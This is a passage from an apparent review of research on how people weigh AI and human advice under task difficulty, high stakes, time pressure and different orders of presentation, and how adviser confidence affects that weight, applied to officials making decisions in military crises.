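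The explanation is also unclear. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people may treat agreement as the standard when a question has no correct answer, or may feel that they know less than the adviser. One could also expect people to take less advice on such questions, because advice cannot make an answer more accurate if no answer is correct. Bailey and colleagues cite one experiment in which people took more advice on a demanding factual question than on a matter of personal taste.

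### When a hard judgment is also important

High stakes may change how people respond to a difficult question, though they do not make the question harder. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, tested this with a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. In the procedure, as described in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Task* (2016), participants saw a photograph of a person and then had to pick that person out of a line-up of four. Two people working for the experimenters answered first and gave the same wrong answer on 26 trials.

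Baron and colleagues varied the importance and difficulty of the task. They told some participants that it was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would receive $20, and told others that it was only a pilot study. In the easy version, participants saw the first photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten. In the hard version, they saw the photograph for half a second and the line-up for one second.

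Participants who thought the task was important copied the others' wrong answer less often than those who did not when the task was easy, but more often when it was hard. This is probably because people sometimes go along with an obvious error to avoid embarrassment, but stop when accuracy matters. If they cannot tell which answer is right, wanting to be accurate gives them a reason to trust the others.

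This result supports the idea that a serious and confusing situation could make people depend more on advice. But the participants faced two people who agreed with each other, and had to answer aloud in front of them. An official who reads a recommendation on a screen is under less social pressure, unless colleagues have already accepted it. The prize was also small, and seeing a photograph for only half a second is a very specific kind of difficulty.

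By contrast, higher stakes can make people more careful with AI advice, at least when they are allowed to leave a question unanswered. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, and some could earn money for accuracy. In the third study, those with money at stake asked for AI advice much less often and declined to answer more often. A fourth study, with 853 participants, removed the choice of whether to receive advice, and money again made people who saw AI advice more willing to say they didn't know.

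The two sets of results may be compatible. Baron and colleagues' participants had to choose someone from the line-up, so those who were unsure could only guess or follow the others. An official can sometimes wait for more information, but in a crisis waiting may be dangerous.

### Judging an adversary's intentions

Suppose satellite images show troops gathering at a border, and an official must judge whether the neighbouring country's leader intends to invade. The stakes are very high, and the question is hard for both the official and an AI system. Some officials will know more than others. The system may have processed thousands of reports that the official has not read, while the official may have met the leader several times.

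If the leader has already decided whether to invade, the question has a correct answer, but it is hidden from the official. If the leader hasn't decided, the official is forecasting a choice that hasn't been made. Either way, the judgment differs from a matter of taste because an invasion would settle it. But if the official sends reinforcements and no invasion follows, nobody may ever learn whether the leader had planned one. Officials would then have trouble finding out how good the system's advice on such questions is.

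Counting the troops, by contrast, resembles the task in the experiments by Bogert and colleagues, and a system trained on many similar images could well be better at it than the official. The US Army Research Office funded that work as part of a programme on decisions by groups of people and machines, according to the University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*. Bogert and colleagues suggest that people may be less comfortable relying on algorithms for subjective judgments, so the effect they found might not extend to judging intentions.

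If the tendency to rely more on advice for hard questions extends to officials using an AI system in a crisis, it could lead them into error. Predicting an invasion may be even harder for the system than for the official, because it has few past invasions to learn from and an adversary may be trying to deceive it. Its advice would then deserve less weight just when the official felt most in need of help. Officials could be more likely to make this mistake if the system has counted troops correctly all week, because accurate counting is little evidence that it can predict what the troops' commander will do.

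## What time pressure does to the use of advice

Time pressure could make people use advice either more or less. Someone with little time to work out an answer has fewer reasons of their own to weigh against the adviser's, so they may be more inclined to follow the advice. But using advice also takes time. A person has to read it, compare it with their own view and decide how much to change their answer. Someone without time for this can keep the answer they already have.

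Time pressure can make people more or less likely to take advice, depending on whether they lack time to form a judgment or to revise one. Suppose an AI system warns that an approaching aircraft is probably hostile. An official who has looked at the radar track for ten seconds and has only a vague impression may well accept the warning. An official who has studied the track for five minutes and concluded that the aircraft is a lost airliner will probably keep that conclusion if the warning reaches him ten seconds before he must decide.

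### Which stage the limit shortens

Experimenters create time pressure in several ways. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) used a hard deadline. When the countdown ended, the next bag appeared, and a missing answer counted as "no threat". Others show a running clock but accept late answers. Still others limit how long people can look at the evidence, but not how long they take to answer. A hard deadline forces people to answer with whatever they have worked out so far, while those watching a clock may hurry more than they need to.

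Consumer Researcher's *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* summarises a meta-analysis of 83 papers on time pressure and risk-taking. Time pressure made people more willing to take risks in experiments that compared a time limit with no limit than in those that compared a short limit with a longer one. Experiments on advice also use both comparisons, so their results may differ for the same reason.

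*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) tests the two predictions most directly. The study separately varied how long people had to look at the problem initially and how long they had to make the final decision. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestions when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of the initial viewing time depended on the task. People also tended to keep their first answers.

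This supports the idea that people who must revise in a hurry keep their first answer. It also means an experiment that shortens both stages may combine two opposite effects, so it could find no change in the use of advice even if time pressure affected both stages.

### When people see the evidence only briefly

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only the time participants had to examine the evidence. They showed 129 online participants in the United States 78 pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

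Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds and on 14.8% after seeing them for ten. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on the system, but they also offer a simpler explanation, which is that people with less time to look made more mistakes in their first answers, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more occasions to switch. The table separates these two explanations. Its second and fourth columns are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

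| Viewing time | First answers wrong | Answers switched | Switches per 100 wrong first answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 32.4% | 14.8% | 46 | 79.8% |
| 5 seconds | 34.5% | 17.0% | 49 | 79.3% |
| 2 seconds | 37.2% | 17.7% | 48 | 77.6% |

Because the system was nearly always right, the number of wrong first answers roughly equals the number of disagreements. By this estimate, participants switched to the system's answer in just under half of their disagreements with it. When they saw the faces for less time, they made more mistakes at first, but this proportion barely changed.

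Confidence may explain why. When the system was right, participants switched to its answer on 30% of trials if they had called their first answer a guess, and on 7% if they had called it definite. But Hua and colleagues found similar patterns of confidence at all three viewing times. If people feel almost as sure after a shorter look, they have no obvious reason to defer more to the system.

Hua and colleagues also expected participants in a hurry to accept more of the system's errors. Participants' accuracy fell after they saw wrong advice, by 31% of its initial level with ten seconds of viewing time, 45% with five and 44% with two. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.29), but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The team's earlier experiment, with easier faces, showed the expected pattern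 but no significant effects.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found a similar benefit from being able to correct hasty answers. Their participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage, either alone or with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice after participants had inspected the image themselves, and the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for people working alone. In another, the advice came first, and the shorter limit reduced accuracy with or without the aid.

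Rieger and Manzey found no improvement in accuracy under time pressure among people with a highly reliable aid in either experiment. Their accuracy might have improved if the pressure had made them follow the aid much more closely. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they were still overruling it too often or at the wrong times.

### Experts watching a clock

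The clearest reported increase in the weight of advice comes from *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after three-quarters of the time, but the experts could still answer after the countdown ended.

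The experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it (p = 0.005, one-sided test for an increase). The difference is small. An official who starts with an estimate of 40% and receives advice of 80% would end up 2.4 percentage points higher with the larger weight. The experts' confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, so a loss of confidence probably does not explain the increase.

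Even the small increase may be partly an artefact of the formula. Rosbach and colleagues divided the distance between an expert's two estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice:

weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars remove the direction of a movement, so moving away from the advice also counts as using it. With two weeks between the estimates, some movement would happen by chance. Suppose an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60%, and the expert ignores the advice but is not perfectly consistent. If the second estimate is equally likely to be 35% or 45%, the formula gives an average weight of 0.21. With 30% or 50%, the average rises to 0.38. The usual formula, left untrimmed, gives an average of 0 in both cases.

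If the countdown only made the experts' answers less consistent, the measured weight of the AI's advice could rise even though the experts didn't use the AI more. A group that estimated the same images twice without AI would have shown how large this effect was, but the study had no such group.

Rosbach and colleagues also expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes, but the bias appeared weaker. Their expectation had support from a study by Ask and Granhag, which found that criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on their existing beliefs than on outside information. Rosbach and colleagues measured the bias on images where the expert's two estimates and the AI's all erred in the same direction. They compared how far the expert's first estimate was from the AI's with how far the final estimate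 was from it. The slope relating the two distances was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it.

That slope is hard to separate from the weight of advice. If an expert always moves a fraction w of the way to the advice, a fraction 1 − w of the original distance remains, so the slope is 1 − w even if the expert has no preference for advice that agrees with them. Slopes of 0.65 and 0.56 correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44. The apparent fall in confirmation bias may therefore be the increase in reliance measured in another way. Less consistent first estimates would also flatten the slope.

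Still, this is one of the few studies in which experienced professionals made a kind of judgment familiar to them. It gives some reason to think that time pressure makes experts rely slightly more on AI, though the true increase could be smaller than 0.06.

### More agreement or poorer detection of errors

Time pressure might make people accept more advice of every kind, or it might make them worse at telling right advice from wrong. An official who only agrees more often will do better with a good AI system and worse with a bad one. But if the official can no longer tell when the system is wrong, human review loses its main benefit.

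The invented figures below show how to tell the two apart. They cover 200 cases in which a person's first answer differs from the advice. The advice is right in 100 of these cases and wrong in the other 100.

| | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | All switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| More agreement under pressure | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Poorer detection under pressure | 30 | 30 | 60 |

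In the last row, people under time pressure follow wrong advice more often and right advice less often, but a count of switches alone would show no effect.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, counted the two kinds of switch separately. They asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer, which was wrong for half of the reviews. Participants normally earned $0.50 for each correct decision. In the timed condition, they earned it only if they decided within 30 seconds, as shown by a countdown clock that kept running past zero. In a third condition, they had no time limit but lost $0.80 for each wrong answer.

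Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw either highlights on the words in the review that had influenced the answer or a short explanation written by ChatGPT. The written explanations were persuasive but not good evidence for the answer, because ChatGPT could produce one for either answer.

Under the time limit, people who saw written explanations corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the AI was right and kept fewer of their own correct answers when it was wrong (last row of the table). Both changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028 and p = 0.009). Both measures also fell among people who saw highlighted words. Among people who saw no explanation, time pressure had little effect on how often they corrected their mistakes, but they gave up correct answers more often.

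Haduong and Smith conclude that people in a hurry relied heavily on the AI, and one participant told them so. But the results for people who were given explanations fit better with their becoming worse at telling good advice from bad. If they had simply relied on the AI more, they would also have corrected more of their own mistakes.

Participants in the timed condition took about 20 seconds per decision, compared with 30 seconds in the other conditions. They could have met the limit at their normal pace, so they seem to have responded more to seeing the clock than to a real shortage of time. Haduong and Smith suggest slowing such people down, an approach they take from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023).

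When people stood to lose money, they instead spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but they did not consistently use it better. When the advice came with highlighted words, they corrected more of their own mistakes and resisted wrong advice as well as they did without the threat of a loss. When it came with written explanations, they did worse on both measures. An official in a crisis faces a deadline and serious consequences for a mistake at the same time, but Haduong and Smith tested the two pressures separately, so their results don't show how they combine.

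Their measurements are also rough. People working alone were right only slightly more often than chance, and each person saw eight reviews per condition. Someone whose first answers were right half the time would have had about two chances to correct a mistake and two to resist wrong advice. The table lists identical accuracy figures for all three explanation groups, but according to the text, the group with written explanations did significantly better.

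Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, studied a task closer to military work. Participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice, and had either 12 or 25 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload. Accuracy covers both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so lower accuracy does not mean that they accepted advice more often.

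Tatasciore and Loft also varied how much of its reasoning the system showed. More information helped people use the advice accurately but did not reduce the harm from time pressure. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, written explanations helped only when people had no time limit. Officials may therefore gain little from a good explanation if they don't have enough time to consider it.

### Why some studies find no increase

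Rieger and colleagues asked 45 participants to search images of luggage for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. After a brief preview, participants could see only the parts of the image they uncovered with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much they searched. Each participant worked alone half of the time and, for the other half, had an aid that gave its answer before the image appeared.

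Accuracy was 90.4% with a 10-second limit and 83.7% with a 5-second limit. People with only 5 seconds searched less of the image before deciding that a bag was safe, and they missed more weapons. But Rieger and colleagues found no sign that they depended more on the aid. The difference between working alone and working with the aid was about the same under both limits.

Participants had little reason to depend on this aid, because it was right 85% of the time, compared with 88.3% for people working alone. Rieger and colleagues also point out that earlier experiments, which did find greater reliance under pressure, used much stricter time limits. In those experiments, people may have had no realistic way to do the task themselves.

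In one of the earlier experiments, by Rice and Keller in 2009, people with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, according to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. People in a hurry tended to comply with the aid and did at least as well as it did. The follow-up experiment suggests that time pressure helps in this way only when the target is hard to find.

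These results are consistent with one another if people rely more on advice when they don't have enough time to do the task alone. A time limit would then have little effect on a task easy enough to finish within it, but the same limit could make people rely on advice much more for a hard task. How much time is enough would also depend on the person's skill. An experienced radar operator might need 10 seconds to identify an aircraft that a new official could not identify in an hour.

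### Human advisers

All of these experiments used advice from machines. There appear to be few direct tests of time pressure with human advisers. Two student theses compared human and AI advice, and neither found that time pressure raises the use of human advice in general.

In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either a human or an AI. The advice was right 60% or 80% of the time. When the adviser was human, time pressure increased agreement with the advice only if it was right 80% of the time. When the adviser was an AI that was right 60% of the time, people with enough time tended to lean against its advice. Time pressure reduced this tendency but did not make people rely more on the AI that was right 80% of the time.

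Van Rossum analysed the answers with a drift diffusion model, which assumes that a person choosing quickly between two options gathers evidence until it reaches the threshold for one of them. Advice seemed to work mainly by moving the starting point towards one threshold, so people leaned towards or away from the recommended answer before they had examined the pattern. Those who leaned towards it needed less evidence to choose it. If officials do the same, an AI system's recommendation could affect how much evidence they need before they act on it.

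*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, found no effect of time pressure or adviser type on how often people followed advice. In a trust game, 71 people decided whether to risk money on another player. They saw how that player had behaved in the past, along with advice labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from another participant. They followed the advice on 41–42% of trials, whichever label it had and whether or not a timer was running.

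The study is too weak to rule out a modest effect. Voorter calculated that it needed at least 104 participants, but it had 71, nearly all of them students aged 18 to 24. For one of the two advisers, the 95% confidence interval includes both a rise and a fall of about five percentage points. The timed trials always came second, so practice or boredom could have hidden an effect of the timer. Participants also gave no answer before seeing the advice, so the figures include cases where they would have agreed with it anyway.

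Voorter notes that the result conflicts with *Unveiling users' algorithm trust* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that time pressure made people follow AI advice more. The results may differ because of the tasks, the timers or the small sample in the thesis.

### How far the general claim holds

The evidence does not support a general rule that time pressure makes people give advice more weight. An increase seems most likely when people have too little time to reach their own answer and the adviser is reliable. They may use advice less when they already have an answer and must reconsider it quickly. Even when people use advice more, the reason can be that they have more mistakes to correct, as in the face-matching experiment. The increase among pathologists was small and uncertain.

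The evidence is stronger that time pressure makes people's unaided answers worse. If an AI system's answers stay as good as before, it may be sensible for an official in a hurry to rely on it more. The danger is that haste also makes the system's errors harder to notice, and the results of Haduong and Smith and of Tatasciore and Loft give some reason to expect this.

A deadline might also make people compromise less often, as Himmelstein and Budescu's model suggests, without changing the average weight they give to advice. To test this, researchers would need to limit the time for the first answer and the time for the revision separately, and count how many people decline the advice, compromise or adopt it. They would also need to include enough wrong advice to measure whether people detect it.

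Most of the experiments used time limits of 30 seconds or less, so it is unclear how these results apply to a crisis that lasts hours or days. An official with six hours has plenty of time to read an AI system's assessment, ask questions about it and think it over. But the official's staff may not have time to collect independent evidence to check it against, especially if they need new satellite images or a reply from an embassy.

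## Judging first or seeing the advice first

In the standard estimate-first judge-advisor experiment, the judge commits to an answer before seeing the advice. In the advice-first order, the recommendation appears with the problem, and an official with 20 seconds to decide has little reason to set it aside and make their own estimate. The usual finding that people discount advice may not apply to this official, who has no earlier answer to prefer.

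### Where people start

Anchoring may explain why the order matters more under a deadline. Adjusting from a starting number takes effort, so people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) draw on work by Epley and Gilovich, who argued that time pressure and mental load make people stop sooner. They also cite Lieder and colleagues, who see stopping early as a reasonable way to trade accuracy for time.

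If people in a hurry stay closer to their starting point, a deadline can favor either the official's view or the adviser's, depending on which one the official starts from. In an invented example, an official's own reading of the evidence points to a 40% chance of attack, and an AI system estimates 80%. The official moves 40% of the way from the starting number to the other one when there is enough time, but only 20% of the way in a hurry.

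| Order | Starting number | Final answer with enough time | Final answer in a hurry | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate-first | 40% | 56% | 48% | Falls from 0.40 to 0.20 |
| Advice-first | 80% | 64% | 72% | Rises from 0.60 to 0.80 |

An official who orders a military alert only above 70% would order one in just one of these four cases, when hurried and shown the advice first.

Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because many judges do not adjust at all. The theory in *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) also fits those judges. It describes a need for closure, a desire for definite knowledge on an issue, which varies between people and situations. This need makes people want an answer as soon as possible ("seizing") and then hold on to it ("freezing"). A judge with no opinion would seize on the adviser's, while a judge who already had one would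 freeze on their own.

In 1993, Kruglanski, Webster and Klem found that a need for quick closure made people with prior information more resistant to persuasion, and people without prior information more open to it. This supports the idea that haste can make people either more or less receptive to advice, but a need for closure is not the same as a deadline, and being persuaded by another person may differ from accepting a recommendation on a screen.

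### Judges who cannot form an opinion

People without an opinion may use advice better than people who have one. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. Half gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The other half were "blindfolded". They saw six people's estimates for a food identified only by a letter and estimated its calories from those alone.

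The blindfolded students missed the true value by an average of 66 calories, compared with 76 for the students who knew what the food was. These students kept their first estimate in 52.5% of cases. As a result, although they had six opinions, including their own, they did about as well as if they had averaged two picked at random. A simple average of all six would have missed by 55 calories.

A second study, with 89 students, tested whether the harm came from having to state a first estimate. Nobody stated one this time, and the groups differed only in whether they saw the name of the food. The errors were almost the same as before, at 66 and 76 calories. Knowing the food was apparently enough for students to form an estimate in their heads and favour advice close to it. An official who knows a subject well enough to form a view immediately may therefore still discount an AI system's recommendation,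 even after seeing it first.

In the third study, 46 blindfolded students estimated a food's calories, then learned its name and could revise their estimate. They changed their answer about 80% of the time, but their average error stayed about the same, going from 64 calories to 66. Learning the name also raised their confidence from 44% to 60%. A separate group who knew the food from the start had an average error of 78 calories.

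The blindfold worked because the advice was good, since it came from several people chosen at random whose errors partly cancelled out. A blindfolded judge depends completely on the advisers and would have no way to notice if all six had made the same mistake. An official with a single AI system has only one recommendation, so there is no other advice to offset its errors.

### Changing only the order

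*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared judging first with seeing the advice first, among people who could form their own opinion in either order. In one of its five studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 online participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Half saw the advice before the photograph. The others guessed, saw the advice and could then revise their guess. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually sensible.

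People who saw the advice first tended to settle on a number slightly above or below it, and they gave fewer answers close to the advice than the estimate-first group did. Rader and colleagues call this "pushing away". The advice-first group also had less confidence in the advice. People who guess first and then see a similar number can treat the match as a sign that both are right, but people who have not yet guessed have nothing to compare the advice with.

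Another study, with 1,232 participants, included bad advice, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw this advice before making an estimate stayed too close to it. People who made their own estimate first were more accurate with both good and bad advice, though both groups did better than people who got no advice.

A habit of adjusting a little from the advice could explain both errors. If the man is 40, a small adjustment makes the answer worse when the advice is 40 and leaves it far too low when the advice is 20. A deadline that cut the adjustment short would then do some good when the adviser was right and more harm when the adviser was wrong.

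### The alien-medicine puzzles

Swaroop and colleagues tested both orders with and without time pressure. Participants played doctors treating aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. For example, one rule prescribed tranquilizers for an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, and the participant had to use another rule to work out whether the alien had low blood pressure. Two medicines were correct for each alien, but one treated more of the symptoms. Participants scored 1 for choosing the better medicine, 0.5 for the other correct one and 0 for an incorrect one.

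The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. Each recommendation came with a short reason that participants could check. Some participants worked alone, some saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and some chose a medicine first and could change it after seeing the recommendation. A fourth group got a random mix of all three. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that matched the participant's final answer.

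Two clocks created the time pressure. One showed the time left in the session. The other counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, turned red at zero and kept counting into negative numbers. Participants could ignore the second clock without penalty.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on the screen in every other shift. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance was 0.51 without the clocks and 0.56 with them, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.13). But people kept hurrying after the clocks were removed. Those who began without clocks worked more slowly in that first shift than in their later shift without clocks, after they had experienced time pressure. The shifts without clocks therefore included many people who were still hurrying.

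In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave 316 people one 20-minute session each, either with clocks throughout or with no clocks. The table leaves out the mixed group.

| Group | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |
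| Advice-first | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| Estimate-first | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |

Time pressure raised overreliance among participants who saw the advice first (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, they also overrelied more than participants who made their own estimate first (p = 0.04), but the two groups did not differ significantly without it.

The extra overreliance did little harm to scores. Time pressure cut the average score by 0.15 for people working alone but by only 0.03 for the advice-first group, which also nearly doubled its speed. In 20 minutes, a person taking 41 seconds per puzzle can finish about 29 puzzles and score roughly 22 points, compared with 16 puzzles and 12 points at the slower pace. Relying on the AI was a good strategy for treating as many aliens as possible. It would be a worse strategy for an official making a single grave decision,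 who could not make up for accepting one wrong recommendation with many quick successes.

The rise from 0.41 to 0.59 may also overstate how much more people deferred to the AI. People working alone made more mistakes under time pressure, so some of the extra matches with flawed recommendations were probably coincidences.

It is also uncertain whether time pressure had a larger effect in the advice-first group. Overreliance rose by 0.18 in that group and by 0.08 in the estimate-first group. The difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.085, calculated from the published standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, overreliance rose by 0.05 in both groups. The direct comparison under time pressure is stronger evidence for the order effect, with overreliance at 0.59 in the advice-first group and 0.44 in the estimate-first group.

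People who overrelied on the advice in the first half of a session usually did so in the second half as well, but personality questionnaires barely predicted who would overrely. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found that judging first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% among people prone to overreliance. The others did about equally well in either order and were usually quicker with the advice first. Requiring everyone to judge first would therefore slow down some people who don't need it.

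### Giving people more time

If people accept wrong advice because they stop adjusting too soon, more time should help them reject it. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from facts such as past failures and absences. The workers first practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then saw its prediction together with the facts about each new student, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide.

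In eight of the 36 test cases, Rastogi and colleagues reversed a correct AI prediction about a student whom participants had a fair chance of judging correctly. Participants rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time under every time limit, so extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree. However, each person saw only two reversed predictions under each limit, and the estimated effect was only just distinguishable from zero.

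A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. Participants had three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they sometimes had good reason to overrule it. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. In the low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong, this group was right 37.5% of the time, hardly better than the 36.4% for a group that had 18 seconds for every case. People who worked without the AI, also with 25 seconds, were right in 61.8% of the same cases, so seeing a wrong answer first lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points even when participants had the extra time.

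Another group had the same time limits but was told whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The group's accuracy in these cases was 43.8%, significantly higher than that of the other groups with AI advice but far below that of people working alone. Extra time may help little unless people also have a reason to doubt the advice.

The shorter limit did not make people follow the AI more, either. In the high-confidence cases, participants with 10 seconds and no explanation agreed with it 84% of the time, versus 88% for groups with more time on average. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the uneven time limits made participants distrust the AI. The result does not fit a simple rule that hurried people stay closer to the advice they see first.

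On longer tasks, having AI help from the start can be better when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read a set of documents, some unreliable or conflicting, and write an essay defending a decision on a civic question. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout, or not at all.

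With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone. With 30 minutes, people who began alone wrote better essays, and those with early access also remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but did little for those who had the chatbot from the start. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in all conditions, so they probably could not have told which arrangement worked better for them.

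The essay task is closer to the work of an official's staff than a puzzle that takes under a minute is. But the scores depended mainly on the number and quality of arguments, and a well-argued essay can still recommend the wrong decision.

### What it costs to judge first

Making people judge before they see the advice, or showing it only in some cases, can reduce overreliance but may also lead them to reject good advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, and participants had no deadline.

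In one experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's answer with every pair of faces or had to press a key to see it. When they had to ask, they did so for only 27% of the pairs. They were also slightly less accurate on pairs the AI had judged correctly (p = 0.049) than when the answer was always shown, because they often made mistakes that its answer would have helped them correct. They did somewhat better on pairs where the AI was wrong, but not significantly. People followed the advice more when they had asked for it, even if it was wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

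In another experiment, 86 people judged each pair first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They kept their correct answer in 84% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them, but they also kept a wrong answer in 41% of the cases where the AI was right. Those who switched to a correct answer were no more confident in it than people who had made a mistake. An official who rightly gives up a first judgment might therefore hesitate to act on the new one.

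Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces overreliance but leads people to reject more good advice. In this experiment, the increase in rejected good advice looks smaller when counted across all decisions. The table converts their percentages into errors per 1,000 decisions.

| Type of error | AI's answer shown with the faces | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
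| Rejected correct advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 19 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

People rejected correct advice less often overall when they judged first, because most of their first answers already agreed with the AI. The 41% figure covers only the pairs they had misjudged at first, which were presumably among the hardest. The difference in total errors was not statistically significant, and each person saw only three wrong AI answers per condition.

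The third row of the table points to a different weakness. When the person and the AI made the same mistake, no warning appeared. Participants knew they would see the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, so they could take the absence of a warning as confirmation.

Judging first can also bias the advice. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to mention their own conclusion when they ask for advice, which can anchor the adviser. An official who has decided that an aircraft is hostile might ask a colleague to confirm it instead of asking what the aircraft is. The colleague's answer would then be less independent, and agreement between the two would be weaker evidence that they were right.

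## Why confident advisers carry more weight

Advisers often indicate how sure they are. An AI system might describe an approaching aircraft as "possibly hostile" or put the chance at 95%, and an official with no time to study the radar track may have little else to judge the advice by. People tend to treat an adviser's confidence as a sign that the adviser is right, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic.

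### When it is reasonable to follow confidence

A judge can reasonably follow confident advisers if they are right more often and have no reason to bluff. Confidence can also add information that a good record doesn't provide because, as Hayre (2025) points out, an adviser's overall accuracy is only a rough guide to whether a particular piece of advice is correct.

Suppose an adviser is right in 60 of 100 cases. She says she is certain in 48 of those 60 cases, and in 8 of the 40 where she is wrong. When she says she is certain, she is right 48 times out of 56, or 86% of the time. When she doesn't, she is right only 12 times out of 44, or 27%. A second adviser is just as accurate but wants people to follow him, so he says he is certain every time. His certainty adds nothing, and he is still right 60% of the time. In general:

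chance of being right when confident = (r × c) / (r × c + (1 − r) × b)

Here r is the share of answers that are right, c is the share of right answers given with confidence, and b is the share of wrong answers given with confidence. A confident answer is more likely to be right than an unconfident one only if c is larger than b, and bluffing raises b.

Calibration is the match between how confident advisers say they are and how often they are right. Well-calibrated advisers are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. An adviser who is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help the judge decide which answers to doubt. To do that, the adviser must also be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, an ability researchers call discrimination. Psychologists who study advice often use "calibration" for both.

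In an early study by Sniezek and Van Swol (2001), more confident advisers persuaded judges more, and both conditions for trusting confidence seem to have held. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the advisers' confidence tended to rise with their accuracy. The advisers also earned rewards when the judges were right, and both sides knew this, so the judges had good reason to believe them.

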